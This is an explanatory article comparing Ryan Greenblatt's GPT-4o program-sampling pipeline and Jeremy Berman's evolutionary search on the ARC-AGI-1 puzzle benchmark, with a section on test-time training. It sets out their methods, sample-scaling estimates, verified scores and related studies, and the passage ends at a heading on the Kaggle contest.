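# Jeremy Berman's evolutionary search and Ryan Greenblatt's program sampling on ARC-AGI

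## The ARC-AGI puzzles and Greenblatt's program sampling

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar rule from very few examples. Each puzzle gives usually about three solved pairs of input and output grids (the demonstration pairs) and a test input whose output is missing. A single rule, different for each puzzle, turns every input into its output. The solver must infer the rule and gets two attempts to produce the missing grid with every cell correct. No puzzle requires language or knowledge of the world beyond basics such as objects and counting.

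For years language models did badly on these puzzles. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, got OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve 50% of a sample of them by having it write thousands of small programs per puzzle and keeping those that worked. He described the method in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), where "SoTA" stands for state of the art. That December Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% on a different set of puzzles with a related method, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Both used a lot of computation on each puzzle, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the search and how much from the model.

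ARC Prize, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run competitions on the benchmark, scores systems on three test sets. Anyone can download the 400 puzzles of the public evaluation set and their answers. ARC Prize does not publish the 100 semi-private puzzles but sends them to commercial models for testing. It uses the 100 private puzzles only for its main contest. Scores on different sets are not interchangeable. The program icecuber, which won the 2020 competition, solved 39% of the public set but only 17% of the semi-private one, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

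ARC-AGI had two leaderboards in 2024. The one with prize money ran on Kaggle, a data-science contest platform. Entries there had twelve hours, about $10 of computing and no internet connection, so they could not use GPT-4o or any other model available only through a company's interface. The second, ARC-AGI-Pub, allowed such models and up to $10,000 in running costs. It ranked entries on the public set and checked them on the semi-private one.

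A system can get from the demonstration pairs to an answer by induction, inferring an explicit rule or program and running it, or by transduction, predicting the output grid directly. Greenblatt's method is inductive. Induction is attractive because the system can check a program by running it on the demonstration inputs and comparing the results with the known outputs, which it can't do with a directly predicted grid.

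### An example puzzle

This invented puzzle is easier than most of the real ones. The digits stand for colours, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

```
          input      output

pair 1    0 1 0      0 1 0
          0 0 0      0 1 0
          0 0 0      0 1 0

pair 2    0 0 0      0 0 0
          0 0 0      0 0 0
          2 0 0      2 2 2

pair 3    1 0 0      1 0 0
          0 0 2      2 2 2
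          0 0 0      1 0 0

test      0 1 0 0    ?
          0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 2
          1 0 0 0
```

A blue cell fills its column and a red cell fills its row. Only pair 3 settles what happens where the lines cross: red goes on top. In Python:

```python
def transform(grid):
    out = [row[:] for row in grid]
    rows, cols = len(grid), len(grid[0])
    for r in range(rows):
        for c in range(cols):
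            if grid[r][c] == 1:          # blue fills its column
                for i in range(rows):
                    out[i][c] = 1
    for r in range(rows):
        if 2 in grid[r]:                 # red fills its row, over any blue
            out[r] = [2] * cols
    return out
```

On the test input this function paints the two left-hand columns blue and then the third row red, which is the right answer.

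### The pipeline

Greenblatt first had to put the puzzles in a form GPT-4o could read. The model accepts images, but Greenblatt found that it could not extract the colours of cells from grids larger than 12 by 12 and was poor even at 8 by 8. He therefore sent every grid as both an image and text. For puzzles whose input and output grids are the same size, the text came in several forms. One gave each cell's colour and a spreadsheet-style address such as A7. Another listed the addresses covered by each connected shape, then listed them again with every shape shifted to the top left corner, so that copies of a shape in different places had the same addresses. Some prompts also listed the changes from input to output. For pair 1 above, that list would be "black to blue at B2 and B3".

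Greenblatt used a different prompt, with its own worked examples, for puzzles whose grids change size. In both kinds of prompt, he asked GPT-4o to reason about the rule, then about how to code it, and then to write the code, and he included several solutions he had written by hand in that order. With images, a prompt was around 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) long. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, compared that length to a 50-page master's thesis.

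He used these prompts to generate about 5,000 programs per puzzle. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt gives a different program each time. Most of the programs were wrong, often because of simple mistakes such as off-by-one errors, which GPT-4o made constantly. Ordinary code then ran every program on the demonstration pairs.

If 32 or more programs reproduced all the demonstration pairs, Greenblatt considered the puzzle probably solved and moved on to the vote. Otherwise he picked the 12 most promising failures for revision. To choose them, he ranked all the programs on each pair by Hamming distance, the number of cells in which two grids differ, and then took the geometric mean of each program's ranks.

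The example puzzle shows what that averaging does. Take four wrong programs: one that fills the column of any coloured cell, one that fills the row of any coloured cell, one that has the right rule but paints blue over red, and one that returns the input unchanged. If tied programs share the better rank, they come out like this:

| Program | Wrong cells (pairs 1, 2, 3) | Ranks | Geometric mean of ranks |
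|---|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Rows only | 4, 0, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 2.00 |
| Columns only | 0, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 4 | 2.52 |
| No change | 2, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2.62 |

The program that does nothing gets fewer cells wrong in total (7) than the one that fills columns (8). The geometric mean ranks the column program higher because it rewards a program for getting one pair completely right. This is sensible, since the column program implements half of the rule and the other implements none of it. Greenblatt also penalized programs that resembled ones he had already picked, and skipped any that failed to produce a valid grid. He reported that the details of this selection made little difference in his tests.

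Then came revision. For each of the 12 programs GPT-4o saw the code, the grids it had actually produced, the grids it should have produced, and, where the sizes matched, a list of the cells that differed. For the blue-over-red program that list has one entry: A2 in pair 3 should be red and came out blue. Swapping the order of the two loops repairs it. A separate prompt with its own worked examples asked for the corrected program. The closest program got 384 attempts at repair, the next 288, the third 224, and so on, falling by about a quarter each time. (Twelve terms of that series add up to roughly 1,500, so the 3,040 revisions that Greenblatt gives as the total per puzzle presumably mean two batches.)

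The last step was a vote, because a program can reproduce every demonstration pair and still be wrong. In the example, a program that extends only the first blue cell it finds passes all three pairs, since none of them contains two blue cells, but fails on the test input, which does. Greenblatt ran all the fully matching programs on the test input, counted how many produced each output grid, and submitted the three most common grids. He used three attempts because the benchmark's original description allowed three. When the matching programs gave fewer than three different grids, he also counted the near misses, weighted by how close they came. He threw out any answer identical to the test input, because no ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has such an answer and do-nothing programs can score well on Hamming distance, as the table shows.

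Each program got only one round of revision, partly because of OpenAI's pricing. A single request could return many programs while being charged for the 30,000-token prompt only once, but each new round on a different program meant paying for a long prompt again. Greenblatt writes in the post that fresh samples are probably cheaper and more effective than several rounds of debugging, but elsewhere in it he writes that a second or third round could help substantially.

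### What sampling and revision each contributed

To save money, Greenblatt measured all this on 100 randomly chosen puzzles from the public evaluation set, separate from the 100 he had used for tuning. V0 to V2 in the table are successive prompts. V0 had only a plain text grid, V1 added the split by grid size and the spreadsheet addresses, V1.1 was a variant of V1, and V2 added the list of changes from input to output.

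| Configuration | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | 1,024 | 25% |
| V1 | 1,024 | 27% |
| V1.1 | 1,024 | 28% |
| V2 | 1,024 | 30% |
| V2 | 2,048 | 34% |
| All four prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
| All four, then revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

With 100 puzzles, the standard error of a score is about 5 points, so the steps from V0 to V1.1 are too small to mean much. The rise from 37% to 50% is more reliable because it compares the same puzzles before and after revision. Greenblatt saw a similar effect on 100 easier puzzles that he had held out from the training set. In both sets, revision solved about a fifth of the puzzles that sampling had failed on. This added about 13 points on the public evaluation puzzles. On the training puzzles, where sampling had left fewer failures, it added 6 points, for a final score of 72%. Greenblatt did not measure how much the step-by-step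 reasoning in the prompts contributed.

He did measure how V2 improved with the number of samples. Plotted against the logarithm of that number, the scores lay close to a straight line, with about 3 percentage points for each doubling. He reckoned the 37% of the mixed prompts to be what 4,096 programs from V2 alone would give, so for *k* programs the line is roughly

accuracy(*k*) ≈ 37 + 3 × log₂(*k* / 4,096)

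A simple model explains this pattern of returns. Suppose that each program for a given puzzle has probability *p* of being right. The chance of at least one right program among *k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which stays near zero while *k* is much smaller than 1/*p* and climbs towards one as *k* passes it. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand programs succeed 63% of the time and four thousand succeed 98% of the time. Each doubling of *k* therefore makes it feasible to solve puzzles for which *p* is half as large. A steady gain of 3 points per doubling means that about 3% of the puzzles fall within each halving of *p*.

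The same line gives an estimate of how many samples revision replaced. At 3 points per doubling, gaining the 13 points from 37% to 50% by sampling alone would take 4.3 doublings, or a little over 80,000 programs (4,096 × 2^4.3). Greenblatt's own figure is 100,000, which matches a slope of 2.8, so the difference is probably just rounding. Revision reached 50% with 3,040 extra programs, so on these numbers one revision raised the score as much as about thirty fresh samples.

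That exchange rate rests on a long extrapolation, since 100,000 is more than five doublings past the largest V2 run in the table. Greenblatt pointed out that the line cannot continue forever, because it would pass 100%, and guessed that it would fail within ten more doublings. But even if the true figure were 30,000, revision would still be far more efficient than fresh sampling. This is probably because a fresh sample has to get the idea and the code right at once, whereas a revision starts from a program that often implements the right idea with a small mistake.

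Improving the prompts had an effect of similar size. According to Greenblatt's fits, V0 would have needed around 43,000 samples to reach 37%, ten times as many as V2, and 1.5 million to reach 50%.

Extrapolating the line suggests that plain sampling would need another 16 doublings from 4,096, or about 270 million programs per puzzle, to reach 85%, the threshold for the contest's grand prize. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a similar estimate of over 100 million. Greenblatt estimated that sampling with revision would need 2 million samples to reach 70%, on the assumption, which he called dubious, that revision would keep fixing a fifth of the failures.

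### The claim to a record and the verified score

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris announced the result on X as 51% against a previous best of 34%. The 51% came from an earlier run, and Greenblatt got 50% when he fixed a bug and ran the method again. The comparison with 34% was wrong because, as Mitchell explains, that was a score on the private set, by a team called MindsAI, while the 51% was a score on a sample of the public set. Greenblatt's method was ineligible for the private contest because it needed internet access and more than twelve hours to run.

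Other systems had already done as well or better on the public set. *State of the art*, a page of reading notes on the benchmark, quotes Chollet's reaction that the best public-set score was about 60% for a combination of different systems and 54% for a single approach, and that private-set scores were generally 10 to 20 points lower. When commenters pointed this out under his post, Greenblatt agreed, wrote that he would not have claimed a record had he known how well earlier work did on the public set, and amended the text. He added that the earlier systems might be overfitted (tuned so closely to the public puzzles that their scores would not carry over to new ones) and that his own probably was not.

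ARC Prize soon tested that. Its first verified scores for Greenblatt's method were 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set, while icecuber fell by 22 points between the two. GPT-4o scored 9% and 5% with direct prompting, in which it is asked once for the answer, without any search. Greenblatt's similar scores on the two sets also partly address concerns about contamination. The public puzzles and their answers are on GitHub, and ARC Prize noted that language models train on GitHub data. If GPT-4o had relied heavily on memorized answers, the score should have dropped on puzzles that were never online. With only 100 semi-private puzzles, noise could mask a drop of a few points, but not one as large as icecuber's. ARC Prize now accepts an ARC-AGI-1 result only if the two scores are within 10 points of each other.

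So Greenblatt's record was on ARC-AGI-Pub. That first table did not include MindsAI, which had reached 43% on the private set, under the much tighter Kaggle limits, by the time Mitchell wrote a couple of months later.

The verified 43% and the original 50% come from different runs. The original run sampled about 8,000 programs per puzzle and allowed three attempts at each of 100 public puzzles. With two attempts, the score falls to 48%. The verified run had to cover 400 public and 100 semi-private puzzles for at most $10,000, or $20 a puzzle, and Greenblatt had said he would submit a version with fewer samples. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists $40,000 beside his name, four times that limit. That figure matches what he said he spent on API calls while developing the method, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the verified run.

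It is less clear how many programs the verified run used and whether it included revision. ARC Prize wrote in September 2024 that Greenblatt got 43% by generating 2,048 programs per puzzle and checking them against the demonstration pairs, and did not mention revision. But its leaderboard announcement describes GPT-4o generating and refining programs, and the community leaderboard refers to refining thousands of candidates. The scores also suggest that the run included revision. In Greenblatt's own test, 2,048 programs from his best prompt, without revision, solved 34% with three attempts, while the verified public score was 8 points higher with two. Revision at its usual success rate on unsolved puzzles would have raised that 34% to about 47%. However, a gap of 8 points is only about one and a half standard errors, and better prompts could account for some of it. The verified run probably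 included revision, and 2,048 may count only the first batch of programs.

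## Berman's evolutionary search: what it kept and what it changed

Jeremy Berman, co-founder of the software start-up Params, read about Greenblatt's 43% and wondered whether existing models could do better if pushed harder. Like Greenblatt's entry, his sampled Python programs and checked them on the demonstration pairs. But it used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could revise the programs over several rounds, each starting from the best results of the round before. It scored 53.6% on the semi-private set. Researchers call this evolutionary search, by analogy with breeding, and Berman named his version Evolutionary Test-time Compute.

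### The algorithm

Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes two tracks that share a first generation. Claude began by writing 50 programs. If one of them reproduced every demonstration pair, the search stopped, to avoid wasting calls on easy puzzles. Otherwise Claude wrote 200 more. If all 250 failed, one track revised the best programs one at a time, as Greenblatt had done, while the other put several programs into each revision prompt.

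| Stage | Material for the prompts | Prompts | New programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | the puzzle alone | 1 | 50, then 200 |
| Single-parent, round 1 | top 10 programs | 10 | 100 |
| Single-parent, round 2 | top 5 programs | 5 | 25 |
| Single-parent, round 3 | top 5 programs | 5 | 25 |
| Pooled, round 1 | 5 groups of programs | 5 | 25 |
| Pooled, round 2 | 5 groups of programs | 5 | 25 |
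| Total | | 31 | 450 |

Berman and ARC Prize both give the maximum as 500 programs and 31 prompts per puzzle. The stages Berman lists add up to 31 prompts but only 450 programs, so 500 is probably rounded up. More than half of the 450 are independent samples from a single prompt, so even a search that runs to the end is largely program sampling.

To choose parents, Berman ranked programs by the number of demonstration pairs they got completely right and broke ties by the number of correct cells in the remaining grids. This puts the four wrong programs for the example puzzle in the same order as Greenblatt's geometric mean: blue over red, rows only, columns only, no change. But if a program leaves one wrong cell in every pair, Berman's rule ranks it below any program that solves one pair and gets the others badly wrong, whereas Greenblatt's would usually rank it above. This difference could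 matter because a program with the same small mistake everywhere is often easy to repair.

At the end, Berman chose the two best-scoring programs across both tracks whose outputs on the test input differed, and submitted those outputs. Without a vote, his method is more exposed to programs that pass the demonstration pairs by luck, such as the one that extends only the first blue cell in the example puzzle. In Greenblatt's method, other passing programs could outvote a lucky one. Berman's search stops as soon as one program passes, and his score rates all passing programs equally. Having two attempts helps because one answer can be right even if the other is wrong.

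It is unclear how many points he lost to this, but a search can lose points when choosing among candidates. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, ran a related search on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Their candidates included a correct program for 57.25% of the puzzles, but a weighted vote picked the right answer for only 52%.

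### Pooling

The second track addresses a weakness of always breeding from the top scorers. In Berman's example, a puzzle has three demonstration pairs. Thirty programs solve pairs 1 and 2, one program solves only pair 3, and none solves all three. If the search takes the ten best programs as parents, all ten come from the group of 30. The search loses the only program that solves pair 3 and can get stuck improving programs that all fail that pair.

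Berman's remedy, which he calls pooling, puts several parents into one revision prompt and includes, for each demonstration pair, at least one program that solves it, if one exists. For each pair, the code finds the three programs that do best on it, so a task with three pairs can have a pool of up to nine different programs. Claude then uses the pool to write a new program. The count of 31 prompts implies five pools per round, presumably one built around each of the top five programs.

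The example puzzle shows why this might work. The columns-only program solves pair 1 and the rows-only program solves pair 2. Revising either program alone means discovering the other half of the rule from the grids. A prompt with both programs already contains the code for filling columns and rows, so the model only has to work out which colour fills columns, which fills rows, and which goes on top. In genetic algorithm terms, ordinary revision resembles mutation and pooling resembles crossover, in which offspring combine parts of two parents.

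Pooled prompts are long, so they cost more, and Berman thought that models attend less to material in a long prompt. He reasoned that if a pooled prompt costs twice as much and raises accuracy by only 30%, the money is better spent on running the single-parent prompt twice. He therefore ran both tracks. He did not report a run without pooling, so his results don't show whether pooling helped.

### What came from Greenblatt

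Much of the rest of Berman's method came from Greenblatt. Besides the Python programs, Berman reused one of Greenblatt's step-by-step reasoning prompts with a few tweaks, and found that other wordings worked about equally well. Like Greenblatt, he gave the model each grid's dimensions, along with the grid as an image, as plain text and as a nested Python list. He also kept the split by grid size, but used only one worked example for each kind of puzzle. He found that one example worked better than two or three, and suspected that models focus better on a short prompt.

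| | Greenblatt, June 2024 | Berman, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Programs per puzzle | about 8,160 | up to about 450 |
| Share that are revisions | 37% | up to 44% |
| Rounds of revision | 1 | up to 3 |
| Programs in a revision prompt | 1 | 1, or several when pooled |
| Early stopping | skips revision if 32 programs pass | stops if any program passes |
| Final choice | vote among passing programs | two top scorers with different outputs |

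Berman did not introduce revision. Greenblatt had written code for several rounds of revision and then removed it, and *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* lists further rounds among the untried ideas. It also lists stopping early on puzzles that the model solves consistently, with an estimated saving of 25% to 35%. Berman's search largely tries these two suggestions on a newer model, and its most original part is pooling.

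### The 60-puzzle test

Berman designed the search by trial and error, using about $3,000 of credit from Anthropic. He ran one controlled comparison, testing two versions of the search on 60 training puzzles with 200 calls to Claude per puzzle. The "shallow" version used all 200 calls to write independent programs. The "deep" version wrote four generations of 50 programs, with each generation after the first based on the best earlier programs. The shallow search solved 42 puzzles and the deep search solved 45.

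The deep search solved three more puzzles than the shallow one, which is weak evidence that it is better. The difference is 5 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 8 points if the designs had been tested on separate samples of puzzles. They were tested on the same puzzles, which makes the comparison more precise, but the evidence is weak even if the deep search solved everything the shallow one did plus three more. If the designs were equally good, each puzzle that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and all three would favour the deep search one time in eight. If the shallow search also solved some puzzles that the deep one missed, the gap is even easier to explain by chance. To detect a true advantage of 5 points four times out of five, with the designs disagreeing on 15% of the puzzles, Berman would have needed about 470 puzzles, more than the 400 in the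 whole public evaluation set.

He also pointed out that 19 of the deep search's 45 solutions came from generations two to four. This is weak support for evolution, because fresh samples would have solved more puzzles too. The deep search's first 50 programs solved 26 puzzles, and the next 150, bred from earlier ones, solved 19 more. The shallow search began in the same way, so its first 50 programs should also have solved about 26. It finished with 42, so its remaining 150 programs solved around 16. The deep search's later programs therefore solved about three more puzzles than the shallow search's, which is the same as the gap between the two totals.

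Berman's observations of the programs are more persuasive. On puzzles that only the deep search solved, the shallow one had often produced many programs that were one or two cells away from correct. Revision is good at fixing such programs, as Greenblatt's improvement from 37% to 50% had already suggested. Berman also warned against going too deep. With few attempts per generation, the search has little chance of finding a new idea and keeps reworking the mistakes of the parent programs. He compared choosing how deep to search to setting the learning rate when training a model.

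The later paper *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three evolutionary methods on five optimization tasks, with many combinations of independent runs and rounds per run. The best way to split a fixed budget between runs and rounds changed with the method, the task and the size of the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. A test at 200 calls on easy puzzles is therefore weak evidence about the right design for 450 calls on harder ones.

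### Evolution against sampling at equal budgets

Pourcel and colleagues ran the closest thing to a proper test on ARC-AGI-1. They had five open models each write 6,000 programs per puzzle on the public evaluation set under two conditions. In one, all 6,000 were independent samples, and in the other, 3,000 were samples and 3,000 were revisions. An algorithm chose which program to revise next, favouring those that solved more demonstration pairs but sometimes exploring others. Revised programs could be revised again. Both conditions ended with a vote.

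| Model | One program | 6,000 samples | 3,000 samples and 3,000 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 1.00% | 5.63% | 14.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 14B | 1.00% | 12.63% | 19.87% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 1.50% | 12.88% | 25.25% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 1.75% | 18.50% | 25.62% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.50% | 19.75% | 26.25% |

Revision beat sampling alone with all five models, by 6.5 to 12.4 points. These results cover 400 puzzles, so they are much better evidence than Berman's three puzzles. However, they only support revision over sampling alone, and Greenblatt's method already included revision. Pourcel and colleagues did not compare one round of revision with several at the same budget. Each of their revision prompts contained only one program, so they did not test pooling either. They also found that more search stopped improving the 7B model's results after about 5,200 attempts unless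 they trained it further.

*From Reasoning to Generalization* (2025), by contrast, found that repeated sampling generally beat refinement. It compared nine ways of using four reasoning models on the same 400 puzzles, with at most 12 attempts per puzzle. The two results are probably compatible. After 3,000 samples, a search can pick a program that is nearly right and revise it. With only 12 attempts, there are few programs to choose from, and each attempt used to repair a bad idea leaves one fewer for finding a good one.

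This suggests choosing between sampling and revision during the search, as *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) does. Its method keeps a tree of answers and, at each step, uses the scores so far to estimate whether a new answer or a revision of an existing one is more likely to score well. On coding and machine-learning tasks, it beat both repeated sampling at the same budget and a tree search that fixes in advance how many answers to draw at each point. Berman had proposed something similar for his own system. It would drop families of programs that stopped improving and continue promising ones past the fourth generation, the limit he had set to fit the contest's budget.

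Studies outside ARC-AGI are less favorable to evolutionary search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared purpose-built evolutionary systems with two simple alternatives in four domains, including mathematical bounds and machine-learning competitions. One alternative sampled programs independently, and the other sampled them in sequence, conditioning on earlier ones. In every domain, at least one of the two matched or beat an evolutionary system under the same budget. The sequential version also builds on earlier attempts, so these results are stronger evidence against complex evolutionary systems than against revising programs.

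The comparison is difficult partly because it is unclear what counts as an equal budget. Berman and Pourcel and colleagues both counted calls or programs, but a revision prompt includes the failed program and its outputs, so it is longer than a fresh one. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the effect by replaying 600 logged runs on five tasks. One program from an evolutionary method used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample. When they gave both sides the same number of tokens and excluded programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Revising a good program kept raising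 the score there, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt was almost as good and used far fewer tokens. The margins are lower bounds, because evolution was still improving when the comparison ended.

The sixfold ratio probably does not carry over to ARC-AGI. It comes from tasks where a fresh prompt holds only a task description, so adding programs multiplies the prompt's length. Greenblatt's prompts were already about 30,000 tokens long without any failed program in them, and one small Python function adds little to that. Single-parent revision should therefore cost only slightly more than sampling, at least with prompts that long. Berman's remark about the price of pooled prompts does apply, however. The percentages don't carry over either, since they measure how good a schedule or a geometric arrangement is, while an ARC-AGI answer is either right or wrong. Near misses worth editing seem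 to favour revision on the Heilbronn problem, and ARC-AGI has them too.

### Where the extra 10.6 points came from

Berman's 53.6% and Greenblatt's 43% are comparable because both are scores on the 100 semi-private puzzles, though with so few puzzles the size of the gap is uncertain by several points. In Greenblatt's fit, accuracy rises 3 points with each doubling of samples, so gaining another 10.6 points would take about 3.5 doublings, or 12 times as many samples. Yet Berman used fewer programs than Greenblatt, at most 450 per puzzle. If Greenblatt's verified run used 2,048 per puzzle, the lowest figure that ARC Prize's accounts suggest, that was already about 4.5 times Berman's maximum. By this estimate, Greenblatt's method would need about 50 times as many programs as Berman's to reach the same score.

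The fit is only a rough guide, because it describes GPT-4o without revision on public puzzles. Berman's own test, on easier puzzles and with a different model, suggests a very different slope. Going from 50 to 200 samples raised the shallow search from roughly 26 to 42 solved puzzles, or about 13 percentage points per doubling.

The most obvious explanation for the difference is the model, but the models' scores with direct prompting are not a reliable way to measure its contribution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 14% on the semi-private set with direct prompting, and GPT-4o scores 5%. Subtracting these from the final scores leaves gains from search of 39.6 points for Berman and 38 for Greenblatt, which would make the better model responsible for nearly all of the gap. However, a single attempt can be a poor predictor of how a model does in a search. Pourcel and colleagues found that the 7B and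 14B Qwen models each solved 1% of the puzzles with one program but were 7 points apart after 6,000 samples. The 9-point difference between Claude and GPT-4o could likewise have grown or shrunk once each had hundreds of attempts.

Even so, most of the gain probably came from the model. Berman generated at most about a fifth as many programs as Greenblatt, which should have lowered his score. Both almost certainly relied on revision, so the well-supported benefit of revision over sampling can't explain much of the difference between them. The search could still have contributed through its extra rounds and pooling, but the only direct evidence that the extra rounds helped is a gap of three puzzles.

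In *arc_agi*, the developer ctpang, whose 2025 system builds on Berman's, estimated the cost per puzzle at $29 for Berman and $400 for Greenblatt by multiplying their respective 500 and 8,000 programs by the price of one direct prompt. Neither figure is the cost of a verified run, since the leaderboard allowed an average of $20 per puzzle. Berman's search stopped early on many puzzles, and Greenblatt's $400 refers to the larger June version and ignores the discount for drawing many programs from one prompt.

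Running Berman's search with GPT-4o, or Greenblatt's pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would separate the two causes. Berman tried GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 models during development but published no scores for them. He found Claude the best at reasoning and coding, though the others often solved particular puzzles more efficiently.

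## Test-time training, the other leading approach of 2024

Test-time training briefly trains a model on the puzzle at hand, storing what it learns in the weights. Greenblatt and Berman left the model unchanged and put what they learned from their searches into the next prompt. After test-time training, the model predicts the output grid directly, so the method is usually transductive. According to *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025), Jack Cole of the MindsAI team first suggested the method for ARC-AGI. By the end of 2024, it had produced the two best scores on the private set.

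### The method on the example puzzle

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download and change. They first trained it on synthetic puzzles, some from existing code that produces new examples of the 400 public training puzzles and others from 6,426 puzzle generators that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote. This taught the model the general format, but nothing about any particular test puzzle.

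At test time, the only training data are the demonstration pairs, because the answer to the test input is missing. The method holds out each pair in turn and trains the model to predict that pair's output from the others. The example puzzle has three pairs, so this gives three smaller puzzles, or six if the two remaining pairs appear in both orders.

Six puzzles are still very few, so the method makes more by flipping, rotating and recolouring them, up to a limit of 250. Rotating the example by a quarter turn gives a puzzle in which blue fills rows and red fills columns. Swapping the colours gives one in which blue goes on top. Each version has its own rule, which all its pairs share. The model therefore has to work out the rule from the pairs it is given, and can't just memorize that blue fills columns.

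Training lowers the following loss, where θ stands for the weights being trained, *d* runs over the small puzzles, and the held-out pair comes last, as pair *K*:

loss(θ) = − Σ_*d* Σ_{*k*=2…*K*} log p_θ(*y*_*k* | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*_{*k*−1}, *y*_{*k*−1}, *x*_*k*)

Here *x* is an input grid, *y* is its output, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns to the correct output. The sum starts at the second pair because nobody could infer the rule without seeing an example. With three pairs, the model learns to predict the second output from one example and the held-out output from two.

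Training changes only a LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") adapter and leaves the original weights frozen. The adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to each original weight matrix *W*, giving *W* + *BA*. At the width used here, 128, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a sixteenth as many numbers as the matrix. The system trains a separate adapter for each puzzle and discards it afterwards.

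The model then predicts the test output from all three demonstration pairs. It does this for the original puzzle and for five rotated or flipped versions, with the pairs in two different orders each time, which makes 12 predictions. The system undoes the rotations and flips, then votes in two rounds. It first picks up to three candidates from each version, then submits the two most common grids among these candidates.

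The example puzzle also shows a weakness of the training step. Only pair 3 shows which colour goes on top. When pair 3 is held out, the other two pairs don't determine the colour of its crossing cell, and the rotated and recoloured versions train the model towards different answers. The model has to get this detail from pair 3, which is back in the prompt for the final prediction.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 80 public puzzles with a smaller model of 1 billion parameters. The full method solved 29 puzzles, against about 5 without test-time training. It solved 13 without the flips, rotations and colour changes, 18 with isolated pairs in place of the small puzzles, and 22 with a single adapter shared by all puzzles. The paper prints some of these numbers with percent signs, but they are counts of puzzles, since it describes the drop from 29 to 18 as both "11-task"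 and 38%. The full method therefore solved 36% of the puzzles, not 29%.

### Results on the public set

The full results cover all 400 public evaluation puzzles. Some of the results use models from a Cornell University team, which had trained one model to predict grids and another to write Python programs (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*).

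| Grid-predicting model | Test-time training | Cornell's program writer | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (Akyürek) | no | no | 18.3% |
| MIT (Akyürek) | yes | no | 47.1% |
| Cornell | yes | no | 53.0% |
| MIT (Akyürek) | yes | yes | 58.5% |
| Cornell | yes | yes | 62.8% |

Akyürek and colleagues also give 61.9% for the last row. The difference may come from puzzles with more than one test input, for which they gave partial credit only in their final table.

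Part of the jump from 18.3% to 47.1% came from the vote over transformed puzzles, which only the second figure includes. Li and colleagues tested their own versions of training and voting separately. Their grid-predicting model solved 29.1% of the puzzles by itself, 35.3% when it ranked its answers by how probable they were under several transformations, 39.3% with test-time training alone, and 43.0% with both. Training therefore added 8 to 10 points. It probably added more for the MIT model, because that model started from a much lower score and the MIT procedure was stronger, raising the same Cornell model to 53.0%.

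### Why programs still helped

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether induction and transduction solve the same puzzles. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same synthetic puzzles, one to write a program (induction) and the other to predict the grid (transduction). In the main comparison, one copy failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. When they repeated the training with different random starting points, models trained for the same method kept solving the same puzzles, so the difference was not just luck in training.

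Programs did better at counting, exact computation and rules that combine several steps, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI similarly argue in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) that program search struggles with perceptual puzzles because there are almost unlimited ways to frame them. They also object that people have to build a lot of guidance into the search. This objection applies less to Greenblatt and Berman, who used a general-purpose model to generate the programs.

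The two methods are easy to combine because only programs can be checked against the demonstration pairs. The Cornell system samples programs first. If any program reproduces all the pairs, the system uses that program's answer, and otherwise it uses the predicted grid. With up to 20,000 programs per puzzle, induction alone solved 38% of the public set, transduction alone solved 43%, and the combination solved 56.75%.

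Better test-time training shrinks this advantage. The Cornell grid predictor originally solved 42.2% of the puzzles that the program writer could solve. Akyürek and colleagues found that it solved 73.5% of them with the MIT procedure. The program writer solved 38% of all the puzzles, and the roughly one quarter of these that the grid predictor still missed amounts to about 10 percentage points. This matches the rise from 53.0% to 62.8% when programs were added. Part of the original difference therefore came from weak transduction, but a sizeable part remained.

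### The Kaggle contest

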